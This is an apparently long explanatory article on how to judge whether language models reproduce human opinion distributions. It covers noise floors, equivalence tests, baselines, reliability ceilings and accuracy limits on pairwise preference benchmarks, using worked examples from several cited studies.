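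Subtraction overcorrects when the real error is large, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge. Suppose 50% of a population choose an option, a model gives it 70%, and the evaluator has 25 respondents. The true TVD is 0.20, and the expected observed TVD is about 0.202 because noise reduces the error almost as often as it increases it. Subtracting the floor of 0.08 leaves only 0.12. This overcorrection is largest in the smallest groups, so it could hide a real difficulty with rare profiles. It is more reassuring that error was also unrelated to rarity in groups of at least 100 people, where the researchers made no subtraction, but that check excludes many of the rarest combinations.

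Squared differences allow a cleaner correction, because noise adds to them by a known amount:

$$\sum_i(\hat p_i-\hat q_i)^2-\sum_i\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{n_1}-\sum_i\frac{\hat q_i(1-\hat q_i)}{n_2}$$

For independent samples, the average of this quantity is almost exactly the true squared distance, whether the real difference is large or small. It can be negative for a single item, and evaluators should keep the negative values when averaging. The researchers used it to show that real groups are further from the general population as features accumulate. The squared distance was 2.5 times as large with three features as with one.

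### How similar is an unrelated comparison?

Rennard and Xypolopoulos needed a different kind of reference point for the study's main question. They represented a model's error on a question as a list of differences between its shares and people's. If the model uses both features of a profile, its error on the pair should resemble the sum of its errors on each feature alone. If it ignores one feature, its error on the pair should resemble its error on the other feature alone.

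They measured resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of differences point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For GPT-4o-mini, the median similarity was 0.94 for the sum and 0.96 for the better of the two single features. These scores are less impressive given that an irrelevant explanation, the error for a randomly chosen attribute that was not in the profile, had a median similarity of 0.84.

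The unrelated attribute scored so high because the model was already wrong about the average American, and that error carried over to every profile. When the researchers subtracted the shared error, the similarity for the unrelated attribute fell to 0.28. A high similarity, like a low divergence, is informative only if a comparison that should fail scores much worse.

The single-feature explanation matched GPT-4o-mini's error better than the sum did in 78.4% of cases. In artificial data with the same kind of noise, it matched better 40.3% of the time when both features counted fully and 84.3% of the time when one was ignored, so 78.4% is close to what a model that ignores one feature would produce. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had similar rates of 79.1% and 77.8% on the two waves they were tested on, although GPT-5.5's TVD from people was more than a third lower than GPT-4o-mini's.

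### Failing to find a difference

A model's divergence can stay near the noise floor because the model matches people, or because the evaluator has too few answers to show that it doesn't. A standard significance test has the same limitation. It assumes that two populations are identical and rejects this if the observed difference would be unlikely under that assumption. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that researchers often wrongly conclude that there is no effect when a result is nonsignificant. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a nonsignificant result can also occur when an effect is real but the sample is too small or too variable to detect it.

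With 20 answers a side, for example, a test at the usual 5% level would detect a difference between shares of 50% and 60% only about one time in ten. Detecting it 80% of the time would take almost 400 answers a side.

In *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) proposed a significance test to decide whether a model represents human opinion. They argued that cut-offs for a divergence are subjective, whereas a test has a defined error rate. Their method pools the human and model answers, repeatedly shuffles them into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the difference between the groups each time. The test rejects the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal if few of the shuffled differences are as large as the observed one.

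They applied it to GPT-3.5-Turbo on 498 contested questions from OpinionQA, asking the model to answer as a member of various demographic groups. For every group, the test found a difference on at least 75% of the questions. The share of groups with a detected difference rose from about 35% on the questions that divided people least to nearly 100% on those that divided them most.

This is good evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model, did not match these groups. The questions without a detected difference are much less informative. People tended to agree more on those questions, so the shares may have had less room to differ. The test also detects smaller differences as the data grow. With 20,000 answers on each side, a difference between 50% and 51% is statistically significant, though few evaluators would call it misalignment. Evaluators still have to decide how large a difference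 matters, because the test only shows whether one is detectable.

Researchers can make a null result more useful by reporting the smallest effect they could probably have detected. Rennard and Xypolopoulos did this when they tested whether instruction tuning caused models to ignore race. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B kept race in profiles 10.8 percentage points less often than race's influence on real opinions warranted, and tuning changed this shortfall by 0.6 points. Their design had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5.9 points, which is 2.8 times the standard error. The result makes it unlikely that tuning caused most of the shortfall, but a change of three or four points could have gone unnoticed.

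### What twenty identical answers show

Suppose a model gives the same answer 20 times. Its observed rate of dissent, meaning answers other than the majority's, is zero, but its true rate may be higher. If the true rate is $r$, the probability of 20 identical answers is $(1-r)^{20}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is 13.9%. The 95% upper bound on the model's dissent is therefore about 14%. In general, the bound after $n$ identical answers is

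$$r_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n$$

It takes 59 identical answers to show that dissent is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. The same bound applies to people. If all ten annotators agree, up to 26% of the population could still disagree. When ten unanimous annotators match 20 identical model answers, the TVD is zero, but a quarter of people could still reject an answer that the model always gives.

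These bounds require independent answers. At temperature zero, where the model gives its most probable answer, repeating a prompt a thousand times tells an evaluator little more than asking once. At higher temperatures, repetition shows how the model responds to that exact prompt, but not to other wordings. If a model chooses A for 19 wordings of a question and B for the twentieth, an evaluator who uses only one of the first 19 will miss the exception.

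Answers to the same wording tend to be alike, so they provide less information than answers to different wordings. With $m$ answers per wording and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$. If an evaluator collects 20 answers to each of ten wordings and the correlation is 0.5, the 200 answers are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. Adding wordings would increase the effective sample size far more than adding repetitions.

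Published intervals sometimes leave this variation out. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which tests how well models turn written rules into structured workflows, uses one temperature-zero output per condition. It acknowledges that its intervals do not cover repeated generation, paraphrased prompts or reordered examples.

### Testing for equivalence

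No statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero unless researchers measure the entire population, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out. They can instead test whether the difference is too small to matter. The evaluator first chooses an equivalence margin, $\Delta$, which is the largest difference that would be acceptable, and then tries to reject two hypotheses:

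$$H_1: d\le-\Delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad H_2: d\ge\Delta$$

Here $d$ is the true difference between the model's share and people's. Rejecting the first hypothesis rules out a model share that is too low, and rejecting the second rules out one that is too high. An evaluator who rejects both can conclude that the difference is within the margin. This procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. With a 5% error rate for each test, it gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

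Suppose 190 of 200 people choose an option and a model chooses it in 196 of 200 independent answers. The difference is 3 percentage points and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{200}+\frac{0.98\times0.02}{200}}=0.018$$

The 90% interval is 3 points plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, or about 0 to 6 points. The shares are therefore equivalent at a margin of 10 points but not at a margin of 5. The difference is also not significant in an ordinary test ($p=0.10$), so at the 5-point margin the evaluator has shown neither a difference nor a match.

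With ten times as many answers and the same shares, the interval would run from about 2 to 4 points. The difference would then be statistically significant, but the shares would also be equivalent within a 5-point margin. Four models showed this kind of result in *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean. Their results differed significantly between the two languages in paired tests, but by no more than 4.8 points, and all four passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

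For an item with more than two options, the evaluator can require the interval for every option's share to lie within the margin. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because a match requires all of them to succeed.

### Where should the margin come from?

Lakens recommends setting the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. Medicine sometimes has a natural reference for this. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, where patients feel slightly better, rather than the same, once their score changes by 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. Nobody has established an equivalent figure for human preferences, and researchers working with language models choose their margins in very different ways.

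*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points to test whether eight models near the top of its scale are equivalent. It justifies this margin by the gap of 30 to 48 points between those models and the next tier, and it also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. The gap shows that 5 points is small compared with the differences between tiers, but a difference of that size can still affect users.

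*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) bases the margin on the variation between human annotators. The test compares agreement in all-human groups with agreement after a model replaces one annotator. This gives the margin a clear meaning, since people already tolerate that much variation in one another. But it also makes equivalence easier to establish when annotators are inconsistent, and the inconsistency may reflect unclear instructions rather than an acceptable range of views.

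*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes testing whether a model reproduces the size of an effect found in people, such as the change in answers between two versions of a question. It suggests a margin of 0.01 for responses on a scale from 0 to 1. With yes-or-no answers, comparing just one pair of evenly split shares at this margin would take about 43,000 answers each from the model and from people for an 80% chance of establishing a match. Comparing two effects would take more.

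Because no margin is obviously right, evaluators should also report the smallest margin at which equivalence holds, so that readers can apply a stricter or looser standard to the same results. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* does this alongside its chosen margin of 5 points. One system based on GPT-5.3-chat was equivalent to GPT-5.2 at 5 points but to Opus 4.6 only at 7. The best GPT-4.1 system was equivalent to GPT-5.2 only at 12.

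### A margin in points or in ratios?

If the dissent rate is 5% among people and 2% in a model's answers, the difference is 3 percentage points, but dissent is two and a half times as common among people. Under a margin set in percentage points, this difference counts the same as one between 50% and 53%.

In the logistic choice model, the people's share corresponds to a latent preference gap of 2.94 and the language model's to a gap of 3.89, a difference of 0.95. With 200 answers from each side, the 90% interval for that difference runs from about −0.04 to 1.93. Although the data establish that the two shares are equivalent to within 10 points, the language model's odds of choosing the popular option could still be almost seven times as high as people's.

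The choice of margin also determines which items need the most data. The table shows how many answers each side must provide for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true shares are identical.

| Margin | Both shares are 50% | Both shares are 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 430 | 80 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,710 | 325 |
| 0.5 units of latent preference | 275 | 1,440 |

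The saturated item needs about a fifth as many answers as the evenly split one when the margin is set in percentage points, but about five times as many when it is set in latent preference. It needs more in the second case because almost all the information about latent preference comes from the few dissenting answers.

The better margin depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict the result of a vote can reasonably treat 95% and 98% as close. For someone studying whether a model represents minority opinions, the margin should limit the ratio between the two dissent rates, because a drop from 5% to 2% removes more than half the dissent. A developer worried about harmful answers may care only about increases in dissent from a safe majority, and would then need only one of the two tests.

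A 10-point margin is also too wide for saturated items. If more than 90% of people choose an option, a model that always chooses it is within 10 points of them and will pass the test given enough data. Passing is therefore almost no evidence that a model has matched people's preferences on such an item. The margin would have to be smaller than the share of people who choose something else for the test to distinguish a match from a model that always picks the majority option.

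### How many answers would reveal the difference?

Sample-size results offer another way to interpret a JSD. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, considered someone who knows two distributions exactly and receives $N$ independent answers from one of them. The task is to decide which one. The best rule multiplies the probabilities of the answers under each distribution and chooses the distribution with the larger product. If the JSD is $d$ bits, the error rate will be at most $\varepsilon$ when

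$$N\ge\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{d\ln2}$$

An error rate of 5% requires no more than 300 answers when the JSD is 0.0144 bits, the noise floor in the five-option example. Halving the JSD doubles the number of answers needed. Because JSD grows with the square of a small difference in shares, a difference half as large requires four times as many answers.

The best rule's error shrinks exponentially with $N$, at a rate called the Chernoff information. The proof shows that this rate is at least as large as the squared Hellinger distance, which is at least as large as the JSD in nats. Because the proof uses a lower bound on the rate, the resulting number of answers is sufficient but often more than necessary. For shares of 50% and 60%, the bound is about 590 answers, while a direct calculation gives about 265. An evaluator who has to estimate both distributions from samples faces a harder task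 and needs more than 500 answers from each side for similar error rates.

Richter and colleagues also analysed a cruder rule, in which each answer counts as one vote for the distribution that makes it more likely and the majority wins. This resembles asking many judges to each guess whether a single answer came from a person or a model. Under this rule, $2\ln(1/\varepsilon)/d^2$ answers are sufficient, or about 29,000 for the same JSD of 0.0144 bits. Voting wastes information because it gives a barely informative answer as much weight as a very informative one.

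The second bound holds only if each vote is more likely to be right than wrong, whichever distribution is the true one. The proof omits this condition. Suppose the candidates are a 50–50 split and a 60–40 split in favor of A, so that every answer of A counts as a vote for the second. If the true distribution is the even split, about half the votes will be wrong however many answers are collected, and the majority will be wrong about half the time. The first bound does not have this problem.

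### How many people is a model worth?

A divergence is hard to interpret without knowing what the user loses because of it. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) express a model's accuracy as the number of real people whose answers would be about as informative. They imagine the model as a call centre staffed by a fixed number of people drawn at random from the population. Repeated calls give a more precise estimate of what those staff think, but no further information about everyone else.

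To estimate the number of staff, the method uses questions for which human answers already exist:

1. It takes the first $k$ simulated answers to each question and calculates a confidence interval for the average, widened by a fixed factor.
2. It counts the questions on which the human average lies outside this interval.
3. It increases $k$, which narrows the intervals, until they miss the human average too often.
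4. It takes the largest $k$ before that happens and divides it by a correction for the initial widening.

The more accurate a model is, the more answers it can provide before its intervals become misleadingly narrow. On 385 opinion questions from OpinionQA, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. On 412 school mathematics questions, where models had to predict how often pupils would answer correctly, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer. A survey of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, so 10,000 simulated answers from GPT-4o would appear far more precise than they were.

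For two-option questions, the number of people is inversely related to a chi-square divergence with the model's shares in the denominator. If people's share is $p$ and the model's is $q$ on every question, a 95% confidence level gives approximately

$$\text{number of people}\approx\frac{3.84\,q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

The result is about 81 people when the shares are 60% and 70%, and about 84 when they are 95% and 98%. On this measure, a 3-point difference near the ceiling is therefore about as large as a 10-point difference in the middle. In the earlier saturated example, where 95.3% of people and 99.97% of the model's answers favoured the same option, the model would be worth less than one person, even though the TVD is only 0.047.

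That makes the measure useful for detecting models that almost never dissent, but also sensitive to how rarely they dissent. The theory excludes models that always give the same answer, and the experiments used a more cautious interval than the one behind this formula. The figure also depends on the harder questions in a set, because the intervals must cover the human average on nearly every question. For the opinion questions, the researchers converted the five options into scores and compared only the averages, so a model that always chose the middle option would match a population split evenly between the two extremes.

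## What should a divergence be compared with?

To interpret a divergence, an evaluator needs two reference scores, one from a respondent with no information about people and one from a second sample of people. A total variation distance (TVD) of 0.10 is poor if a uniform responder, which gives every answer equal probability, scores 0.05, and excellent if two samples from the same population typically differ by 0.12. Evaluators can set each reference in several ways, and a model that looks good against one can fail against another.

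### SimBench's score

The SimBench benchmark builds its lower reference into the score. Hu and colleagues divide a model's TVD by the TVD of a uniform responder:

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(\text{people},\text{model})}{\mathrm{TVD}(\text{people},\text{uniform})}\right)$$

The uniform responder scores 0, and anything further from people scores below 0.

This formula becomes unreliable on a single item as people approach an even split, because the denominator approaches zero. Suppose people split 52 to 48 and the model predicts 55 to 45. The model's error is 0.03 and the uniform responder's is 0.02, so S is −50. If people split 98 to 2 and the model predicts 95 to 5, the model's error is still 0.03, but the uniform responder's is 0.48, so S is about 94.

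Hu and colleagues therefore use one denominator for each dataset, the uniform responder's average TVD over all the items in that dataset. If a dataset contained only these two items, that average would be 0.25.

| People | Model | S, item's own denominator | S, shared denominator | Uniform responder, shared denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52/48 | 55/45 | −50 | 88 | 92 |
| 98/2 | 95/5 | 94 | 88 | −92 |

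The uniform responder's score still averages 0, so a model's average score over the dataset shows whether it did better than random answers, but its score on a single item no longer does. On the 52/48 item, a score of 88 looks excellent but is worse than the uniform responder's 92. Scores from different datasets are also hard to compare. A TVD of 0.10 gives a score of 60 on a dataset where the uniform responder's TVD averages 0.25, and a score of 0 where it averages 0.10.

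Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8, the highest of the 45 models in the 2025 benchmark. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Newer models probably do better, because scores rose with model size and had a correlation of 0.94, across eight models, with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

The best model's score of 40.8 means that its error was about 40% smaller than the uniform responder's. Hu and colleagues conclude from this score that the model's predictions are closer to a uniform distribution than to people's answers, but the score does not include the distance between the model and the uniform distribution. Suppose people split 80 to 20. A model that predicts 62 to 38 and one that predicts 98 to 2 both have a TVD of 0.18 from people and a score of 40. The first is closer to uniform (0.12) than to people, while the second is much further from uniform (0.48). When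 the score uses an item's own denominator, a score above 50 guarantees that the model is closer to people, but with a lower score it could be closer to either.

SimBench has no corresponding upper reference. To score 100, a model would have to reproduce each human sample exactly, including its chance variation. If every item in a dataset had a true majority of 80% and ten raters, a predictor that gave the exact population shares would score about 68. Most SimBench groups are far larger, so their limit is much closer to 100.

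### Baselines made from human answers

A model can easily beat a uniform responder when people have a clear favourite. Moon and colleagues also used stronger baselines in their replication of the Korean noodle experiment. In the original experiment in 2010, 52 people in their twenties considered 12 promotions: a coupon, a quantity discount, a free gift and a prize draw for each of three brands. For each promotion, they said whether they would buy noodles, which brand and how many packs. Ten models answered the same questions five times for each combination of personal profile and promotion.

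The first baseline ignores the promotion and always gives the human answers pooled over all 12 promotions. The second gives only the average human answer for each promotion, or the favourite brand for the question about brands. The third is the uniform responder. The table shows the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) for the first two questions and the mean Wasserstein distance, in packs, for the third.

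| Question | Best model | Pooled human answers | Average or favourite | Uniform responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy or not | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.209 |
| Brand | 0.014 | 0.074 | 0.216 | 0.109 |
| Number of packs | 1.467 | 0.641 | 2.665 | 4.623 |

Whether a model does well on the number of packs depends on the baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on this question, would score 68 on a scale like SimBench's, where the uniform responder scores 0. But it was more than twice as far from people as the pooled human answers were. On whether to buy, the four models that always said yes had a JSD of 0.025 and would score 88, but the pooled answers were far closer to people. Brand was the only question on which some models beat all three baselines. Five of the ten had a lower JSD than the pooled answers, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's was much lower.

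Moon and colleagues attribute the poor results on quantity to models giving too narrow a range of answers. This fits Qwen3-VL-8B, whose average number of packs was off by only 0.73 while its Wasserstein distance from people was 1.81. It fits Gemini less well, because a Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than the difference between the two averages, and Gemini's averages were off by 1.43 packs, which accounts for nearly all of its distance of 1.47. This reading is tentative because the published figures for Llama-3.2-11B are inconsistent with this limit, so the two measures may not come from the same set of answers.

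The pooled baseline has two advantages over the models. It is built from the answers of the same 52 people it is tested on, and it loses little accuracy by ignoring the promotions because, as Moon and colleagues acknowledge, they changed people's answers only modestly. A company could not build this baseline without surveying people. The baseline also cannot show which promotion sells more noodles, whereas Gemini's average quantities had a correlation of 0.77 with people's across the promotions. The models' estimates of how many packs people buy were clearly wrong, but some were still useful for predicting what changes that number.

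### Predicting people the baseline has not seen

*When Synthetic Users Fail* builds its baselines from half of its survey respondents and draws its test cases from the other half. The data cover 10 questions from the US General Social Survey, with 14,704 respondents, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with 91,774 respondents in 63 countries. The main baseline is a demographic lookup, which gives the most common answer among people with the same characteristics, such as age, sex and education. If there are too few such people, it uses a broader group.

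Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the same characteristics and predicted the answers of roughly 100 people per question. On the US questions, the lookup was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. Logistic regression reached 62.2% with the same information. On the World Values Survey, the lookup was right 38.8% of the time and the best model 27.7%.

This test favours the lookup in one respect. If 60% of people with a certain profile choose A, always answering A is right 60% of the time. A simulator that answers A 60% of the time reproduces the distribution perfectly but is right only 52% of the time. But the models also did worse than the lookup when they stated percentages and the researchers scored the probability they gave to each person's real answer. On the US questions, the average penalty (the negative logarithm of that probability) was 0.84 for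 both Claude models and 0.81 for the lookup, a small enough difference that the models were roughly as informative as the lookup. They were clearly worse on cross-cultural values.

The same models had a JSD as low as 0.011 when the researchers combined everyone's answers to the US questions. The paper calls this essentially the human distribution, but gives no human baseline. On a question with two options, a JSD of 0.011 bits is the difference between 50% and about 62% of people choosing the same option. Two halves of the survey, each with about 4,300 answers per question, should differ by only about 0.0002 bits on a three-option question. The combined answers of the held-out half would therefore almost certainly have had a lower JSD than every model.

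Combining everyone's answers can also hide large errors about groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in simulated answers. Suppose two equally large groups split 55 to 45 and 45 to 55, and a model simulates splits of 90 to 10 and 10 to 90. Overall, both the people and the simulated answers split evenly, so the TVD is zero, but within each group it is 0.35. Anyone who plans to use the simulated answers by group needs a baseline for each group.

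### A statistical generator and a second human sample

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared models with simple baselines and real people. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees, who answered 68 items in spring 2020 about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. The researchers asked 37 models to answer as 100 of these employees, based on profile information such as age, role and sector.

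Their score runs from 0 to 1 and has five parts. The answer shares, measured as one minus the average JSD, count for 25%, and the correlations between items count for another 25%. The internal consistency of a scale and the indirect effect of attitudes to change on performance through engagement count for 20% each. Differences between demographic groups make up the last 10%.

The most important baseline is a Gaussian copula, a statistical generator that uses no language model and reproduces the answer shares for each item and the correlations between items.

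| Source of answers | Overall | Answer shares | Item correlations | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 employees | 0.886 | 0.996 | 0.923 | 0.707 |
| 53 held-out employees | 0.825 | 0.981 | 0.762 | 0.720 |
| Copula, fitted to all 263 | 0.936 | 0.994 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| Copula, fitted to the other 163 | 0.824 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.722 |
| Best language model, MiniMax M3 | 0.814 | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.998 |
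| Each item drawn separately | 0.444 | 0.997 | 0.011 | 0.667 |

The other rows show that 0.814, which might look strong on its own, puts the best of 37 models about level with a generator that has no knowledge of language. The last row also shows that a near-zero divergence can establish little, because drawing each item's answers separately from the human shares reproduces those shares almost perfectly but loses the relationships between a person's answers.

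MiniMax M3 did much worse than the human samples on answer shares, with an average JSD of 0.29. No model scored above 0.90 on that part. MiniMax M3 offset this by matching the indirect effect better than the 100 real employees did. The effect was 0.16 in the full sample, and the estimate from those 100 employees was off by about 0.15. A sample of 100 is evidently too small to measure the effect well, so the model's near-perfect result may partly be luck. If the model had scored 0.707 on the indirect effect, as the employees did, its overall score would have been 0.756.

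The human references also have weaknesses. The researchers scored the 100 employees against a group of 263 that included them, which raises their score. The copula has a similar advantage because it was fitted to the other 163 people in that group. The held-out result avoids this overlap by using 80% of the employees to set the reference values and the remaining 53 to supply the answers. But a sample of 53 is noisier than one of 100, so 0.825 probably understates what 100 new employees would score.

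The copula has to be fitted to real questionnaires, so it cannot replace a model when no human data exist, but the comparison suggests that a model adds little when they do. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also trained a classifier to tell simulated questionnaires from real ones. It identified every model's answers almost perfectly, but could not distinguish the copula's answers from real ones when the copula was fitted to all 263 employees.

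### How to calculate a human ceiling

Many evaluators estimate a human ceiling, the best score that the reliability of the human data allows, by splitting the human sample in half. Tang and Groh (2026) did this for judgements of voices in *VIPBench*. Their 1,290 listeners made 124,876 judgements about whether two recordings came from the same speaker. The 9,800 pairs of recordings include artificial copies of real voices. The listeners reported perceptions rather than preferences, but each pair has a choice distribution with two options, so the method is the same.

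The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the listeners into two random halves.
2. For each pair of recordings, calculate the share of each half who answered "same".
3. Calculate the correlation, $r$, between the two sets of shares.
4. Correct $r$ for the smaller samples, then repeat with other random splits and average the results.

Step 4 uses the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$\rho=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

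Suppose the true shares have a variance of $T$ across pairs, and sampling noise in the full data adds a variance of $E$. Each half has half as many judgements, so its noise variance is $2E$ and $r=T/(T+2E)$. Putting this into the formula gives the reliability, $\rho=T/(T+E)$, which is the proportion of the variance in the full data that reflects real differences between pairs.

In VIPBench, the reliability was 0.705, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 between the halves. A model that knew the true shares could therefore explain at most about 70.5% of the variance in the observed shares. The best model, a voice-recognition system called Resemblyzer, had a correlation of 0.656 with listeners, so it explained 43% of the variance, or 61% of the ceiling (0.430 / 0.705).

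The percentage depends on whether the evaluator uses explained variance or correlation. The ceiling for a correlation is the square root of the reliability, here 0.84, so Resemblyzer reached 78% of it. *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) used the square root when testing how well vision models predict which AI-generated images look authentic to people. Several models reached about 80% of the ceiling, which is equivalent to about 64% in explained variance, close to Resemblyzer's 61%.

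A high percentage does not show that a model and people base their judgements on the same things. In the image study, one family of models predicted authenticity ratings mainly by tracking image quality.

A single person is another possible upper reference. Tang and Groh calculated how often each of the 806 listeners with at least ten trials agreed with the majority of the others. The average was 73%. Resemblyzer agreed with the majority on 79% of pairs, a higher rate than 72% of the listeners achieved. It can beat most individuals and still be far below the ceiling, because the ceiling represents the combined judgement of many people. Comparison with an individual is suitable if a model will replace one annotator, and comparison with the ceiling is suitable if the model will estimate what a population thinks.

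### How agreement lowers reliability

Human data can have low reliability even when people agree. If all the items have similar answer shares, there is little real variation between them, so sampling noise accounts for more of the total. Psychologists call this restriction of range.

| Pair of recordings in VIPBench | Judgements per pair | Average share answering "same" | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
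| Two segments of one recording | 37 | 91% | 0.59 |
| Two recordings of one speaker | 40 | 69% | 0.87 |
| Two different speakers | 39 | 26% | 0.85 |
| A speaker and an artificial copy of their voice | 10 | 59% | 0.58 |

The reliability is almost the same for segments of one recording and for artificial copies, but the causes differ. Artificial copies received few judgements. The general Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability with $k$ times as many:

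$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With four times as many judgements, the reliability for artificial copies would rise from 0.58 to about 0.85, similar to that for two real recordings of one speaker.

Segments of one recording already had 37 judgements per pair. Their shares varied little between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.17 to 0.24 for the other types. Their sampling error was about 5 percentage points, smaller than the 7 points for two recordings of one speaker. But because the shares varied so little, sampling error accounts for roughly 45% of their total variance, which implies a reliability of about 0.55, close to the measured 0.59.

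The same thing happens with saturated preference items. If between 93% and 99% of people choose the majority option on every item, a model can be within a few points of people on each one and still have a low correlation with them. The model would therefore look close to people by TVD but not by correlation. Adding items on which most people choose the other option would raise both the reliability and the model's correlation, without making the share for any single item more precise. Evaluators should therefore calculate the ceiling on the same items they score, and separately for items with high and low consensus.

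### When dividing by a ceiling misleads

Dividing by a ceiling treats all variance that the human data cannot reproduce as noise. Tang and Groh describe this remaining variance in VIPBench as chance variation between listeners. Some of it may reflect real differences between listeners, since earlier research that Tang and Groh cite found that people who know a speaker are less likely to mistake two recordings of that speaker for two people.

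Accuracy at predicting individual answers doesn't measure whether a model reproduces people's disagreement. If people split 60 to 40 on every question and nothing else is known about them, the highest possible accuracy is 60%. A model that always gives the majority answer reaches this ceiling, although its TVD from people is 0.40. Average ratings don't capture disagreement either, so a model that predicts only the average gets full credit however divided the raters are.

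An evaluator can also allow for a model's own inconsistency. Re Depaolini and Hasson calculated an adjusted ceiling that accounts for differences between retrained versions of the same model. In the standard formula, this ceiling is the square root of the human reliability multiplied by the model's. If the human reliability is 0.81, the model's is 0.64, and the model's correlation with humans is 0.60, the model reaches 67% of the human ceiling of 0.90 but 83% of the adjusted ceiling of 0.72. The adjusted figure is useful for studying what kind of information a model has learned, but it is a poor guide for someone who has to use one version of the model, because the inconsistency affects the results they get.

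Scores above 100% usually mean that the reference is not a true maximum. In the Lithuanian study, the copula fitted to all 263 employees scored 0.936, 113% of the held-out human score of 0.825, because the fit included the data it was scored against. A model that outputs the exact population shares can also legitimately score higher than a second human sample, because that sample has its own sampling noise.

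A model's percentage of the ceiling becomes unstable when the ceiling is low. Suppose a study has 100 items, the two halves of the human sample have a correlation of 0.10, and a model has a correlation of 0.25 with the full sample. The reliability is 0.18 and the ceiling for a correlation is 0.43, so the model reaches 59% of the ceiling. But a correlation of 0.10 over 100 items has a standard error of about 0.10. If the correlation between the halves were 0.20, the model would reach 43% of the ceiling. At 0.02 it would reach 126%, and at zero the percentage would be undefined. An evaluator should report the uncertainty in the ceiling as well as in the model's score.

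For a divergence $D$, an evaluator can combine the lower and upper references in one score:

$$100\times\frac{D_{\text{baseline}}-D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{baseline}}-D_{\text{people}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{people}}$ is the divergence between two human samples. If the uniform responder has a TVD of 0.30, the model 0.18 and a second human sample 0.10, the model scores 60, compared with 40 on SimBench's scale. This score fails when the two references are close together. Suppose a population splits 52 to 48 and each sample has 50 people. The average TVD from the first sample is about 0.06 for a uniform responder and about 0.08 for a second human sample. The denominator is then negative, and the uniform responder appears more human than the second human sample. With samples of that size, the item cannot distinguish a well-informed model from an uninformed one.

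## What goes wrong when pairwise preference benchmarks and model judges reach the ceiling?

On a pairwise preference benchmark, disagreement among people limits how high any model can score, and that limit can be far below 100%. Benchmark builders can raise the limit by removing the pairs on which people disagree, but the score then covers only the easier choices. Model judges that rate answers on a scale have a related problem, because their ratings can cluster near the top.

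Pairwise preference benchmarks test reward models and model judges. A reward model gives each answer a score, and its choice is the answer with the higher score. A model judge is a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers or to rate one. Developers use both in place of human raters to train or compare other models. The usual metric is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the system's choice matches the human label.

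### The highest accuracy that divided labels allow

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the first of two answers, and the label is the choice of one person picked at random. A model that chooses the first answer with probability $q$ has an expected accuracy of

$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so the maximum is at one end, where the model always picks the more popular answer. The best expected accuracy on the pair is therefore the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, and the ceiling for a benchmark of $N$ pairs is the average:

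$$A_{\max}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i)$$

Suppose 95% of people prefer the same response on half the pairs, and 60% do on the other half. The ceiling is then 77.5% agreement with individual people, which a model reaches by always choosing the majority's response. A model that chose each response exactly as often as people do would score only about 71%.

A score above the ceiling is possible, but it is usually a reason to check the data. With 200 pairs like these, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, so a score of 80% could easily be luck. With 5,000 pairs, it is about 0.5 points, and 80% would need another explanation. The model may have seen the labels in training, or the estimates of $p$ may be wrong. The labels may also be more predictable than a random person's choices. For example, if one annotator who likes long answers labelled every pair, a model could learn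 that preference and score above a ceiling calculated for the whole population.

In this example, using the majority vote of three people as the label raises the ceiling from 77.5% to 82.0%. Keeping only the pairs on which all three agree raises it to 94.4%. That filter removes 72% of the 60–40 pairs but only 14% of the 95–5 pairs. A model that always picks the more popular answer would therefore score 17 points above the original 77.5% without any change to the model.

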